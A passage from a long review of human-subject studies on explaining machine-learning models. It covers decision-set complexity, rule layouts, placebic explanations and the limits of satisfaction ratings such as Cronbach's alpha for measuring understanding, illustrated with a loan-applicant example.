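Lage and colleagues based their questions on fictional aliens so that prior knowledge would not distort the answers. In the recipe version of their experiments, a machine-learning system had supposedly learned what each alien liked to eat in various settings. In the clinical version, it had supposedly learned which drugs suited each alien's symptoms. The questions had the same logic in both versions, but the recipe decisions were meant to feel low-risk and the clinical ones high-risk.

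Every question was about a new alien, so people could not carry over what they had learned about the last one. An on-screen dictionary showed which group each item belonged to, for example that bagels, rice and pasta are grains. The invented drug names started with the same letter as their drug class, to make them about as easy to handle as familiar foods.

Each line of a decision set linked observations about the alien to groups of food or drugs. An invented example in the same style is "If it is windy and the alien is yawning, it wants fruit or grains." Participants could see the decision set while they did simulation, verification and counterfactual tasks. In the simulation task, they read three observations and chose something that would satisfy the alien.

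There were six experiments, because Lage and colleagues tested three kinds of complexity in each of the two versions:

- To vary size, they used sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with two or five terms in the result of each line.
- To vary the number of new concepts, which they called "cognitive chunks", they used one, three or five. They either defined each concept by name in a line of its own or wrote its conditions out wherever they were needed.
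- To vary repetition, they made the same observations appear two, three, four or five times in a set of six lines.

A cognitive chunk in the loan policy might be "strained budget", defined as an income under 30,000 and debts over 10,000. The refusal rule would then be "if the applicant has a strained budget, refuse". This is shorter than the original rule, but the reader has to find the definition, check both conditions and return to the rule.

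Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each experiment, and analysed the answers of 367 of them, all of whom had got a full set of practice questions right. Each person took part in one experiment and did all three tasks. They used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much each factor added to the response time when the others stayed the same. They included only the times of correct answers.

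| Change to the decision set | Clinical version: change in seconds | Recipe version: change in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each result | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out, not named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the observations | +1.9 | +0.9 |

On these estimates, people needed eight or nine seconds more for a set of ten lines than for a set of two. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both versions, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. The effects of extra lines and extra terms are less certain. Because Lage and colleagues ran 66 tests, they set a stricter threshold for significance. In their results table, both of these effects met the threshold in the clinical version but not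 in the recipe version, although they report the reverse in their text.

The experiment's design explains part of the difference between the time added by a line and by a concept. Readers can skip lines that don't apply to the alien in question, and most lines in a long set don't. Lage and colleagues made every concept necessary for the answer, so nobody could skip one. The six seconds is therefore the time added by a concept that people have to use. A glossary of terms that rarely matter might add much less.

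### Named concepts and repeated conditions

People were 8 to 13 seconds slower with named concepts than with the same conditions written out. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, because names shorten the rules and save the reader from working through the same conditions again.

Some of the extra time is probably due to length. Each named concept took up its own line, so the sets with names were three lines longer on average. At about a second per line, that accounts for roughly three seconds of the difference. The rest may be time spent looking things up, because a reader with a named concept needs two lines to reach an answer instead of one long line. Lage and colleagues suggest that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the disadvantage.

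The effect of a concept may also depend on how familiar it is. Participants in the study by Lage and colleagues met each concept for the first time and used it for a single alien, whereas a loan officer who has worked with "strained budget" for years doesn't need to look it up. Lage and colleagues cite 2016 research by Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster. The result is therefore a reason for caution about terms that an algorithm or a researcher has just made up, but it is weak evidence about a profession's established vocabulary.

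The evidence that repetition matters little is weak. Lage and colleagues found that repeated observations had no significant effect on time, and concluded that designers should worry less about repetition and more about length and new concepts. This bears on Lakkaraju and colleagues' method for building decision sets, which tries to keep rules from overlapping. In the clinical version, the estimated effect of one more repetition was 1.9 seconds, larger than that of one more line, but the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. Based on the published figures, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a small time saving to an increase of about five seconds in the clinical version, or three in the recipe version. Five repetitions in a six-line set are also a mild test, since some methods produce dozens of rules.

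An earlier version of the work gives the main findings some support. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used the same aliens but only the verification task, with slightly different set sizes (2, 6 and 10 lines) and every number of new concepts from one to five. Here too, extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repetition did, and people coped better with one complicated line than with several simple lines that defined concepts for one another. Most of the researchers worked on both versions and the materials were very similar, so the earlier results are not an independent check.

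### Why accuracy hardly moved

None of the changes to the decision sets significantly affected accuracy in the 2019 study. People took longer with ten lines than with two, but were about as likely to answer correctly.

Lage and colleagues attribute the fact that difficulty showed up more in response times than in accuracy to their instructions, which made accuracy the main goal and speed the second. The rules stayed on the screen and there was no time limit, so people who found a set difficult could keep reading. In the pilot studies, when the researchers asked people to answer quickly or within a time limit, accuracy fell sharply because people preferred to give some answer before the time ran out. Lage and colleagues expect that a time limit in the main experiments would have turned the differences in time into differences in accuracy.

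The practice questions probably contributed, because they removed people who could not do the tasks or did not try. Those people might have been the first to make mistakes with a longer set.

Accuracy did vary with the task, however, so it was not stuck at the top of the scale. In the two experiments on size, the odds of a right answer were about a quarter as high for a counterfactual question as for a simulation question in the clinical version, and less than a fifth as high in the recipe version. Counterfactual questions also took 9 to 21 seconds longer across the six experiments. Lage and colleagues think that people first worked out what the rules gave for the original alien and then did it again for the altered one. Similarly, a reader has to trace the path of Ben, the loan applicant, through the decision tree a second time.

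A researcher who measures only accuracy could find no difference between a two-line and a ten-line explanation and conclude that length does not matter. That might be true for a customer with a single letter to read, but with the longer explanations, a loan officer who has to get through the files in a fixed working day will either fall behind or start making mistakes.

### Tables, trees and columns

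Several of the researchers who predicted in 2004 that decision tables would be easier to use than rules later tested this with people. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, decision trees and lists of rules for credit scoring. According to Lage and colleagues, people were more accurate with tables and preferred them.

Not all older experiments favoured tables. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) describes two that favoured other formats. Subramanian and colleagues (1992) asked people to work out investment decisions and found a tree more helpful than a table. Vessey and Weber (1986) found that structured text, with "if", "then" and "else", did better than trees or tables when people had to identify the conditions for a given action. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. A table makes it easy to find the row for a given case, but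 someone who starts from the result has to collect conditions from several rows.

Tables and trees also organise the logic differently, so comparing them tests more than the effect of appearance. Yuan and colleagues therefore kept the rules the same and varied only their layout. The standard layout prints each rule as a line of text, so income may come first in one rule and third in the next. An aligned layout gives each attribute its own column and leaves a gap where a rule doesn't use that attribute. The loan table, with its columns for missed payments, income and debts, has an aligned layout.

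Each person saw one of four versions, and the analysis covered 303 people. One version was unaligned and used letters or words for the values. The other three were aligned and showed the values as symbols, small graphics or both. Each graphic was a row of cells, with filled cells marking the values that met the condition.

The set had 18 rules that predicted a high or low risk of disease. Each rule had up to three conditions, drawn from eight attributes. An algorithm derived the rules from real diabetes data. In a pilot study, people had answered using what they already knew about age and weight, so Yuan and colleagues renamed the attributes after minerals such as calcium and zinc and made up a disease.

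In one task, people learned part of a case, such as a person's high calcium value, then had to find all the rules that could apply and give the most common prediction among them. In the other, they started from a prediction, such as high risk, and had to give the most common value for something like magnesium among the rules that predict it. With the unaligned rules, people took about 40 seconds per question on either task.

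| Aligned layout | Seconds saved when starting from a case | Seconds saved when starting from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Graphics | 19.4 | 11.5 |
| Both | 18.6 | 9.9 |

Alignment alone nearly halved the time for the first task. Adding graphics saved about one more second on that task and about four seconds on the second. Accuracy was high in every group and differed by at most three percentage points from the unaligned version. Confidence was about the same or slightly higher with the aligned layouts, although Yuan and colleagues had predicted that people would feel more confident with ordinary text because they were used to it.

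Changing the layout saved people 18 seconds without removing any rules, while Lage and colleagues found that an extra line added about a second. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but putting existing rules in columns may help as much as developing an algorithm to find shorter ones.

Columns should help most when people compare many rules, as both tasks required. They may help less when someone checks one applicant against one rule, and may even make that rule harder to read, because its conditions can lie far apart. An aligned layout also takes more space. It worked for eight attributes, but a credit model with 60 would not fit on a screen. Yuan and colleagues used only attributes with a few ordered values, such as low, medium and high. They also point out that they tested how well people read the rules, not whether faster reading leads to a better understanding of the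 model behind them.

### Rules against other kinds of explanation

Keeping the content the same is much harder when rules are compared with a different type of explanation. In an experiment with 280 people recruited online, researchers tried at least to equalise the presentation by producing each type of explanation both as text and as a chart. The three types were anchor rules, lists of weights for the attributes, and counterfactuals. Participants saw either an AI system that predicted obesity from 15 attributes or one that predicted reoffending from eight. Control groups saw the predictions without explanations.

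The researchers turned a rule into a chart by drawing a bar for each condition, with its length showing how much that condition added to the prediction's confidence. For example, one rule predicted obesity for people who had a family history of it, were aged between 23 and 26 and did no physical activity. Family history alone gave the prediction 50% confidence, adding the age range raised this to 71%, and adding physical inactivity raised it to 90%.

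After reading the explanation, participants ticked the attributes they thought the AI had used. Precision was the share of ticked attributes that appeared in the explanation. For obesity, the group shown rules did best, with a median precision of 0.9. The group shown weights scored above 0.5, and the group shown counterfactuals scored about 0.3, no better than people who had seen no explanation.

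This is good evidence that people can pick out the conditions of a rule, whereas laypeople often failed to pick out the attributes named in the other explanations. It is weaker evidence that rules give a better understanding of the AI, because the explanations named different numbers of attributes. For one person in the obesity data, the rule named three, the counterfactual two and the list of weights five. Somebody who ticks four attributes can therefore reach a precision of at most 0.75 with the rule and 0.5 with the counterfactual. A counterfactual also describes only one change that would alter the prediction, so the test marks as wrong other attributes that the AI may well have used.

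Presentation had less consistent effects. With the obesity data, people found more of the relevant attributes when rules and weights were shown as text, but did better with counterfactuals shown as charts. Charts also made people more confident in their own predictions. Neither effect was significant with the reoffending data. Each combination of data, explanation type and presentation had 20 participants, so an effect that appears in only one of the two datasets calls for caution.

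An experiment by Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had larger groups and a test closer to forward simulation. It concerned an invented app that predicted whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five attributes: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. In a training phase, 127 participants made 40 predictions. After each one, they learned the app's answer along with a text that depended on their group:

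- The counterfactual group read, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four.
- The causal group read that John was over the limit because he had drunk four units.
- The control group read only that John was over the limit.

Participants then made 40 more predictions without any feedback or explanation. Across both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant. No group had learned very much, since half of the cases were over the limit and random guessing would have scored about 50%.

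On a questionnaire about satisfaction with the explanation, the counterfactual group gave an average of 27.8 points, the control group 25.9 and the causal group 22.8. The order was the same on a questionnaire about trust. On both questionnaires, the counterfactual group gave significantly higher ratings than the causal group, even though the two had not differed significantly in accuracy.

This result does not show that rules fail, because the experiment did not include a general rule. Warren and colleagues start from the long history of if-then rules in AI, but they note that their causal explanations were statements about single cases. "Over the limit because he drank four units" gives no threshold, and it would be false as a general rule, since a heavier person could drink four units and stay under the limit. It also repeats a number that participants could already see in John's data,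 whereas the counterfactual adds a second point, on the other side of the limit. A proper rule would have given the threshold, for instance how many units put a man of John's weight over the limit after two hours on an empty stomach.

In the loan study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, people who had counterfactuals understood their explanations less well than people who had explanations based on the weight of each attribute.

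In the alcohol experiment, people predicted better when they had to consider gender or a full stomach, which each have two possible values, than when they had to consider weight or duration. Between training and test, they improved only on the two-valued attributes, whichever explanation they had read. This may be because the numerical attributes had so many values, since the materials contained 60 durations and 36 weights. These results suggest that a condition such as "income under 30,000" is harder to learn than "has a guarantor", and that two explanations with the same number of conditions may differ in difficulty.

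### When longer rules convince more

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) argue in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that extra length can be an advantage as well as a disadvantage. Algorithms that learn rules nearly always favour short ones. This makes technical sense, because a rule with many conditions may fit chance patterns in past data and fail on new cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues object to the further assumption, often unexamined, that shorter rules are easier to interpret.

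Their argument depends on distinguishing three qualities. One set of rules is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what people already know, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible, but no one would think it justifiable. A forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is both comprehensible and justifiable, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather.

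Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that a short rule can separate classes while leaving out most of what describes them. The rule "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" distinguishes elephants from other animals, but it omits that they are also large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. Learning algorithms look for features like the trunk because they need only one condition that separates the classes. A person who wants to know what a group of customers is like may prefer a fuller description.

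In data on mushrooms, a standard algorithm finds the rule that a mushroom is poisonous if it has a foul odour. This rule covers 2,160 poisonous specimens and no edible ones. A modified algorithm finds a rule with five conditions, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and no bruises, which covers 2,192 poisonous specimens and no edible ones. The longer rule looks more convincing to Fürnkranz and colleagues because it does not rely on a single property.

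Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this intuition with crowdworkers. Algorithms generated 158 pairs of rules about mushrooms, traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities and film ratings. Each pair usually had a short and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases. Participants rated which rule was more plausible on a five-step scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The researchers told them that they did not need to check the facts, and had chosen subjects on which most people could follow a rule but could not tell whether it was true.

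In five experiments on plausibility, not all of them about length, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments. The results showed no sign of a general preference for short rules. In two of the four subject areas, people weakly preferred the longer ones.

This undermines the assumption that people always like short rules best, but it doesn't establish that they like long ones. The preference for longer rules was weak where it appeared and absent in half of the subjects. Content can easily outweigh length. In an earlier experiment by Paulheim, people gave high ratings to the short rule that a city has a high quality of life if it has hosted the Summer Olympics, but low ratings to a longer rule about the number of records made and companies based in the city.

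More recently, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, found broadly similar results for a different kind of system, a program that reasons with logical rules, for example to detect illegal fishing from ships' movements. They produced explanations at several levels of detail by removing more and more of the program's reasoning, then showed them to 123 crowdworkers and five experts. What mattered to people was whether the causes fitted together. They generally preferred the more complex explanations, provided that the lowest-level logical steps were removed. They gave lower ratings when the extra detail was common sense or background they didn't need, and the experts had no use for background knowledge at all.

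Blom and colleagues also review psychological experiments, which have had mixed results. Lombrozo found that people tend to favour simple explanations of alien diseases until they learn that a complex one is more probable. Lim and Oppenheimer found that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. If so, a single rule about missed payments might satisfy Ana in a straightforward case but annoy an applicant with complicated finances.

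### Slower to use, easier to accept

The two lines of research seem to conflict. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite Huysmans and colleagues as evidence for the opposite view, because people in that experiment answered less accurately and more slowly, and felt less confident, when the tables, trees and lists were larger. Lage and colleagues also found slower answers.

But the experiments measured different outcomes. Huysmans and Lage measured how well or how fast people solved a problem using the rules. The crowdworkers who judged plausibility only read two rules and said which they preferred, so an extra condition took only a moment to read and might have reassured them. A rule can take longer to apply and still be more convincing.

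Fürnkranz and colleagues varied length by adding conditions to a single rule, while Lage and colleagues added rules to the set or terms to the results. Lage and colleagues came closest to testing longer conditions in their experiments on new concepts, where people were faster when the conditions were written out than when a short name replaced them, even though writing them out made the line longer. So the evidence that ten rules take longer than two does not show that a rule with five conditions takes longer than a rule with one, although that seems likely when a reader has to check all five.

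A weakness of the plausibility argument is that selecting rules people find plausible could produce explanations that are easy to accept but misleading. If a short and a long rule cover the same cases equally well, the extra conditions don't make the long one more accurate. For example, a bank might use the rule "if there are two or more missed loan payments, refuse", and a longer version might add "and the applicant has borrowed before". Everyone who has missed a loan payment has borrowed before, so both versions refuse the same people. The longer one may sound more considered, but it may also lead readers to think that the bank counts earlier borrowing against applicants, which it doesn't.

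An experiment could settle how far the two effects trade off by showing participants pairs of rules with equal coverage and fidelity, one short and one long, in the same layout. Some participants would judge which rule was more convincing, and others would use the rules to predict decisions and answer counterfactual questions while being timed. The right balance would still depend on the reader. In the alien experiments, people took about nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two. At that rate, a loan officer with 50 files a day would lose seven or eight minutes. Ana has only one letter to read and can spare nine seconds, but she needs to know that the missed payments determined the decision.

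## Satisfaction ratings and what they detect

The crowdworkers who compared short and long rules gave opinions. Many user studies of explanations also rely on opinions, usually by asking people to rate an explanation after reading it. A rating takes a minute, needs no answer key because it can't be right or wrong, and works for any kind of explanation. It is less clear whether ratings can show that one explanation helps people more than another, because people may rate an explanation highly for reasons largely unrelated to what they learned from it.

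### One question or eight

The simplest rating is a single question. In the alien experiments, Lage and colleagues asked people how easy the explanation was to use. Everyone can see what such a question is about, but a single answer is easily distorted, for example when somebody misreads the question or hesitates between two points on the scale. Pay may also have affected the ratings in these experiments. Faster tasks paid better, so people who gave a long decision set a low rating may partly have been reacting to the lower pay for their time.

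Psychologists therefore prefer to use several statements on the same subject and average the answers, so that slips partly cancel out. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, built the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in this way, and other researchers still use it. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. From the psychological literature they collected qualities that people look for in an explanation, such as completeness and usefulness, and turned them into statements. In the final version, people mark their agreement from 1 to 5 with eight statements about the explanation:

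1. It lets me understand how the system works.
2. It is satisfying.
3. It has enough detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the system.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the system is.
8. It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Suppose Ana, the loan applicant, rates a letter saying the bank refused her because she missed three payments. She may rate the first statement high and the seventh low, since the letter doesn't mention accuracy. If the bank added that its rules match its network's decisions in 92% of cases, her total might rise, but she would be no better at working out what the rules imply for another applicant. The total therefore combines several things that a designer may want to know separately.

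Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a checklist with much the same content, which independent researchers fill in before any user sees the explanation. Satisfaction ratings come from users who have worked with the system.

### The expert vote

To find out whether their draft statements belonged on the scale, Hoffman and colleagues held a vote. At a meeting of explainable-AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, 35 people marked each of nine statements as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The researchers converted the votes into a content validity ratio, a statistic that Lawshe introduced in 1975. If *n* of *N* experts vote for a statement, the ratio is:

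CVR = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

The content validity ratio is 1 if everyone votes for the statement, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. With 28 votes out of 35, it is (28 − 17.5) ÷ 17.5 = 0.60.

Lawshe counted only "essential" votes, whereas Hoffman and colleagues also counted "useful" ones, and this choice can decide whether a statement is kept. If 10 experts call a statement essential, 18 call it useful and 7 call it unnecessary, Hoffman's method gives the ratio of 0.60 worked out above, but Lawshe's gives −0.43. Even with "useful" votes included, the average ratio was only 0.43 among voters with doctorates, compared with 0.60 among computer scientists. Hoffman and colleagues cite a critical value of 0.50 but considered the agreement reasonably high for a sample of this size.

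After the vote, the researchers made only one change. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many of the experts found it confusing. It was the only statement for which agreement counted against the explanation. Agreeing with any of the remaining eight counts in the explanation's favour, so a participant who agrees with everything out of politeness gets the same score as one who is delighted with it.

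Most of the voters were computer scientists, engineers or researchers in related fields, and only three called themselves psychologists. Their votes show that people who work on explanations think these are sensible things to ask. Loan applicants might have chosen other statements, and voting cannot show whether people who agree with "I understand" actually understand.

Hoffman and colleagues then tried the scale on explanations of differing quality. A few experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. The researchers wrote bad versions, which were sparse, contained irrelevant details and got some facts wrong. Eight volunteers gave the good versions 42.75 points on average and the bad ones 30.00. The gap is large but, with so few people, narrowly missed statistical significance. Eight five-point statements allow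 at most 40 points, so the volunteers presumably used a longer version of the scale.

Some faults in the bad versions were obvious, such as attributing a phone's good directions to its "really accurate maps". Others would be hard for a layperson to notice, such as the claim that cruise control tries to keep the engine's speed constant rather than the car's. With eight raters, nobody can tell which faults lowered the scores. This matters for rule-based explanations because a rule with the wrong income threshold looks just as good as one with the right threshold.

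### What Cronbach's alpha can and cannot show

Researchers usually support a scale like this with Cronbach's alpha, the statistic that Saha and colleagues used to check their comprehension test. When all the statements have a similar spread of answers, alpha depends on only two things: the number of statements, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*. A correlation is 0 when two sets of answers are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. The formula is:

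alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For eight statements that correlate at 0.54 on average, alpha is 4.32 ÷ 4.78, or 0.90. Two statements with the same correlation would give 0.70, and sixteen would give 0.95. A researcher can therefore raise alpha by adding similar statements, including paraphrases of those already on the scale.

Hoffman and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.86 and called the scale's consistency excellent. But that alpha doesn't match the average correlation they report, 0.71, which would produce an alpha of 0.95. An alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of about 0.43. They report alpha right after the vote and before any ratings of explanations, so it seems to come from the experts' votes. If so, it shows that experts who wanted one statement on the scale tended to want the others, which is little evidence of how users answer.

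The later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), again presents the scale as one of several measures. Most figures from actual users come from other researchers. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), alpha was 0.746. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, found 0.74 among 20 people who tried charts explaining a machine-learning model. Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, found 0.91 among 1,252 people. By the formula, the average correlation between statements was about 0.27 in the first two studies and 0.56 in the third.

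The high alpha may be partly due to the study's design. Some of the 1,252 people had seen a full explanation and others had seen none, so whole groups rated every statement high or low, which raises the correlations between statements. Alpha depends on the group of people using the scale, so researchers can't simply reuse the value from an earlier study.

All of these values pass the usual threshold of 0.7, but none is evidence that the scale measures understanding. Suppose 100 loan applicants rate the bank's letter on the eight statements and then take a comprehension test. Replacing their test scores with random numbers wouldn't change alpha, because the formula uses only the ratings. If applicants who got the loan agreed with all eight statements because they were pleased, and those who didn't get it disagreed with all eight because they were annoyed, the answers would correlate strongly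 and alpha would be high, but the scale would measure little more than who got the loan. This is why Saha and colleagues also checked their test scores against other evidence.

The same problem affects studies that use a separate set of statements for each quality. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare two explanations of why a system had marked product reviews as fake or genuine, one giving reasons in plain language and the other highlighting words in the review. For six reviews each, participants said which explanation was better on satisfaction, understandability, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and mental effort. Each set of statements was consistent, with alphas from 0.71 to 0.88. But after allowing for random error, satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and trust and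 decision support at 0.96. Only mental effort was clearly distinct from the other qualities, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35.

So five of the six measures captured nearly the same thing. Naveed and colleagues compare this to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences each specific judgment, and they advise caution in interpreting differences between the measures. The design may have increased the overlap, since a person who prefers one of two explanations will tend to rate it higher on every measure. Still, the average preference for plain language was 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.31 for understandability, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the second figure adds almost no information to the first. Neither figure measures what people understood, because the participants took no comprehension test.

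### Explanations with nothing in them

A more direct way to test what ratings detect is to have people rate an explanation that contains no information, known as a placebic explanation. For example, the bank might write to Ana, "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria for approval." This has the form of a reason, but she learns nothing from it, because she already knew that the bank had refused her, and a refusal implies that she had not met the criteria. If ratings reflect what people learn, people should rate this letter clearly lower than one that mentions her missed payments.

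The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which reports three field experiments on what it calls "placebic" information. In the best-known one, an experimenter asked people at a copying machine to let them go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one, and some heard only that the experimenter needed to make copies, which added no information. For a small favour, the empty reason worked about as well as the real one, but it didn't help with a larger favour. Langer and colleagues took this to mean that people often respond to the form of a request without thinking about its content, unless something prompts them to.

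Later writers have often cited only the first half of this result. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the article has more than 1,500 citations, many of them unsceptical, and looks for replications. It finds one in Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), which reports four studies, three of them at copying machines. How often people agreed to the request depended on the kind of reason given, so they were evidently paying some attention to its content. In any case, deciding whether to let a stranger go first is a different task from judging an explanation.

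In 2019, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues applied the method to computer systems in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food, with real explanations, placebic ones or none. Real and placebic explanations raised people's reported trust in the system by similar amounts. But if the groups were equal in size, only ten people saw each version, and a study with groups that small can easily miss a true difference.

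Other results are mixed, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews several. Nourani and colleagues found that meaningful and meaningless heatmaps led to different levels of confidence, so people could tell them apart. Liu found that placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. Shymanski and colleagues then ran a larger experiment that included a test of what people had learned.

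### Choosing a pension age

The experiment concerned Social Security, the US state pension. People can start claiming it at any age from 62 to 70, and the monthly payment is higher for those who start later. The longer someone expects to live, the more reason they have to wait. For married couples, benefits based on the other spouse's record complicate the choice. Few participants knew much about the subject. The researchers took the best answers from an online calculator and could measure how far each participant's answer was from the best one.

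Shymanski and colleagues recruited 189 US adults online and assigned 63 to each of three groups. In a practice section, everyone chose claiming ages for ten invented people or couples and had seven and a half minutes to do it. After each choice, everyone saw the best age and the size of their error. One group saw nothing more. The other two also got a message from an "AI agent", which was placebic for one group and informative for the other. (Shymanski and colleagues call the informative messages "actionable".)

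For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic message was that claiming at 70 brings the most money in the long run, which only repeats the answer people had just seen. The informative message was that the person has a long lifespan and should therefore claim late to increase the monthly payments. This amounts to an if-then rule, though without a threshold for "long". A message about couples was even closer to the rules of a decision set. It said that when the spouses' benefit amounts differ greatly, the one with the lower amount will receive spousal benefits and should claim at 67, because these benefits stop growing then.

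Everyone then worked through ten more cases without messages and earned a bonus for accurate answers. These cases required 18 choices, since couples needed two. The average errors, in years, were:

| Group | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

On the test, the informative group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025, where *p* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the messages made no difference). Its advantage over the group without explanations, 0.35 years, was not significant (p = 0.073). The informative group also earned larger bonuses than both other groups, with p = 0.036 against the group without explanations. The bonus fell by a quarter of the maximum for each year of error, up to four years, so any error beyond that did not reduce the bonus further but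 still counted in the error measure.

None of the groups did well. Someone who ignored every detail and always chose 66 would never be off by more than four years. Even the informative group was off by two and a half years on average, so its members had learned something but were far from mastering the subject.

After the test, people rated their agreement with a series of statements on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues averaged the answers into three ratings, each based on three statements:

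- Satisfaction with practice covered how well the practice section had prepared people for the test.
- Satisfaction with the agent covered whether they had enjoyed working with it and were satisfied with its explanations.
- Explanatory power covered whether the explanations had helped them to understand the cases.

The group without explanations gave only the first rating, since the other two would have made no sense to them. The informative group did not score significantly higher than the placebic group on any of the three ratings. Shymanski and colleagues had expected placebic messages to make people more satisfied with the practice section than no messages, but they did not.

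### How to show that two ratings are the same

The lack of a significant difference does not show that people liked the two kinds of message equally, because a small study often misses a real difference. To support the stronger claim, Shymanski and colleagues used an equivalence test, which assumes that the ratings differ by at least a set margin unless the data show otherwise.

The researcher first chooses a bound, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Shymanski and colleagues set it at half a point on the seven-point scale. The researcher then runs two tests. One checks whether the data rule out informative messages being rated higher by half a point or more, and the other checks the same for placebic messages. If both possibilities are ruled out, the true difference is probably smaller than the bound, and the two ratings count as equivalent. Researchers report the larger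 of the two *p*-values.

The equivalence test for satisfaction with the agent gave a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The published statistics imply that informative messages scored about 0.05 points higher, and that the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 0.4 points lower to just under 0.5 points higher. The test would not have shown equivalence with a bound of 0.4 points, or after a correction for the five equivalence tests the paper reports.

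The other two ratings, satisfaction with practice (p = 0.253) and explanatory power (p = 0.416), did not pass. For both, the data show neither a difference nor the absence of one. The statistics imply that the informative group rated practice about a third of a point higher and explanatory power a little under half a point higher. People may well have noticed that the informative messages explained more, but the study was too small to confirm it. Overall, it seems that one of the three ratings failed to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one, and that the other two distinguished them weakly, if at all.

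Shymanski and colleagues also found that placebic messages and no messages led to equivalent errors on the pension test, within a bound of half a year (p = 0.036). But that bound is larger than the 0.35 years by which informative messages beat no messages, so by the same standard, the benefit of a good explanation over none would also be too small to matter. Researchers should justify their choice of bound as carefully as their result, and make that choice before they see the data.

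The materials limit the conclusions as well. Researchers wrote both kinds of message by hand and designed the placebic ones to contain no new information. An algorithm that extracts rules from a bank's network will rarely produce anything so empty. It typically fails by producing a rule that covers few cases or has a slightly wrong threshold, and this experiment included neither. Shymanski and colleagues had found the same advantage for informative over placebic explanations in an earlier study of chess puzzles, so the effect on performance isn't limited to pensions.

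### Ranking explanations and ranking people

The pension experiment also shows that "do ratings track understanding?" is two questions. A designer choosing between a decision list and a decision set wants to know whether people understand the higher-rated form better. A trainer with 50 loan officers wants to know whether the officers who give high ratings are the ones who have understood. Ratings can be useful for one purpose and useless for the other.

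Suppose that each form goes to a group of people, half of whom find the subject easy. These are invented results, with a comprehension test out of 20 and ratings from 1 to 5:

| Form | Weaker half: score, rating | Stronger half: score, rating | Average score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 12, 3 | 16, 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Decision set | 14, 3 | 18, 5 | 16 | 4 |

Within each group, people who understood more gave higher ratings, so the trainer could use the ratings. The designer would see that both forms averaged 4 and conclude that they were equally good, although people understood the set better. If instead everyone rated the set one point higher than the list, but ratings within each group were unrelated to scores, the designer would choose correctly and the trainer would learn nothing from the ratings.

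The real ratings of the practice section resembled the table. Across all 189 people, those with smaller test errors tended to be more satisfied with practice (correlation −0.39), but the rating did not reliably show which group had received the better messages. Ratings of explanatory power followed the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.32. Satisfaction with the agent indicated neither error nor group, and its correlation with error was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

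A correlation of −0.39 is moderate. Its square is 0.15, so satisfaction and error share about 15% of their variation, and a trainer who relied on the ratings would overlook many people who needed help. The correlation may also overstate how well ratings detect these people. Participants saw their error and bonus after every test question and gave their ratings only at the end, so they already knew how the test had gone when they agreed that the practice section had "prepared me well". To find out how much of the correlation came from this feedback, researchers could ask half of the participants for their ratings before the test.

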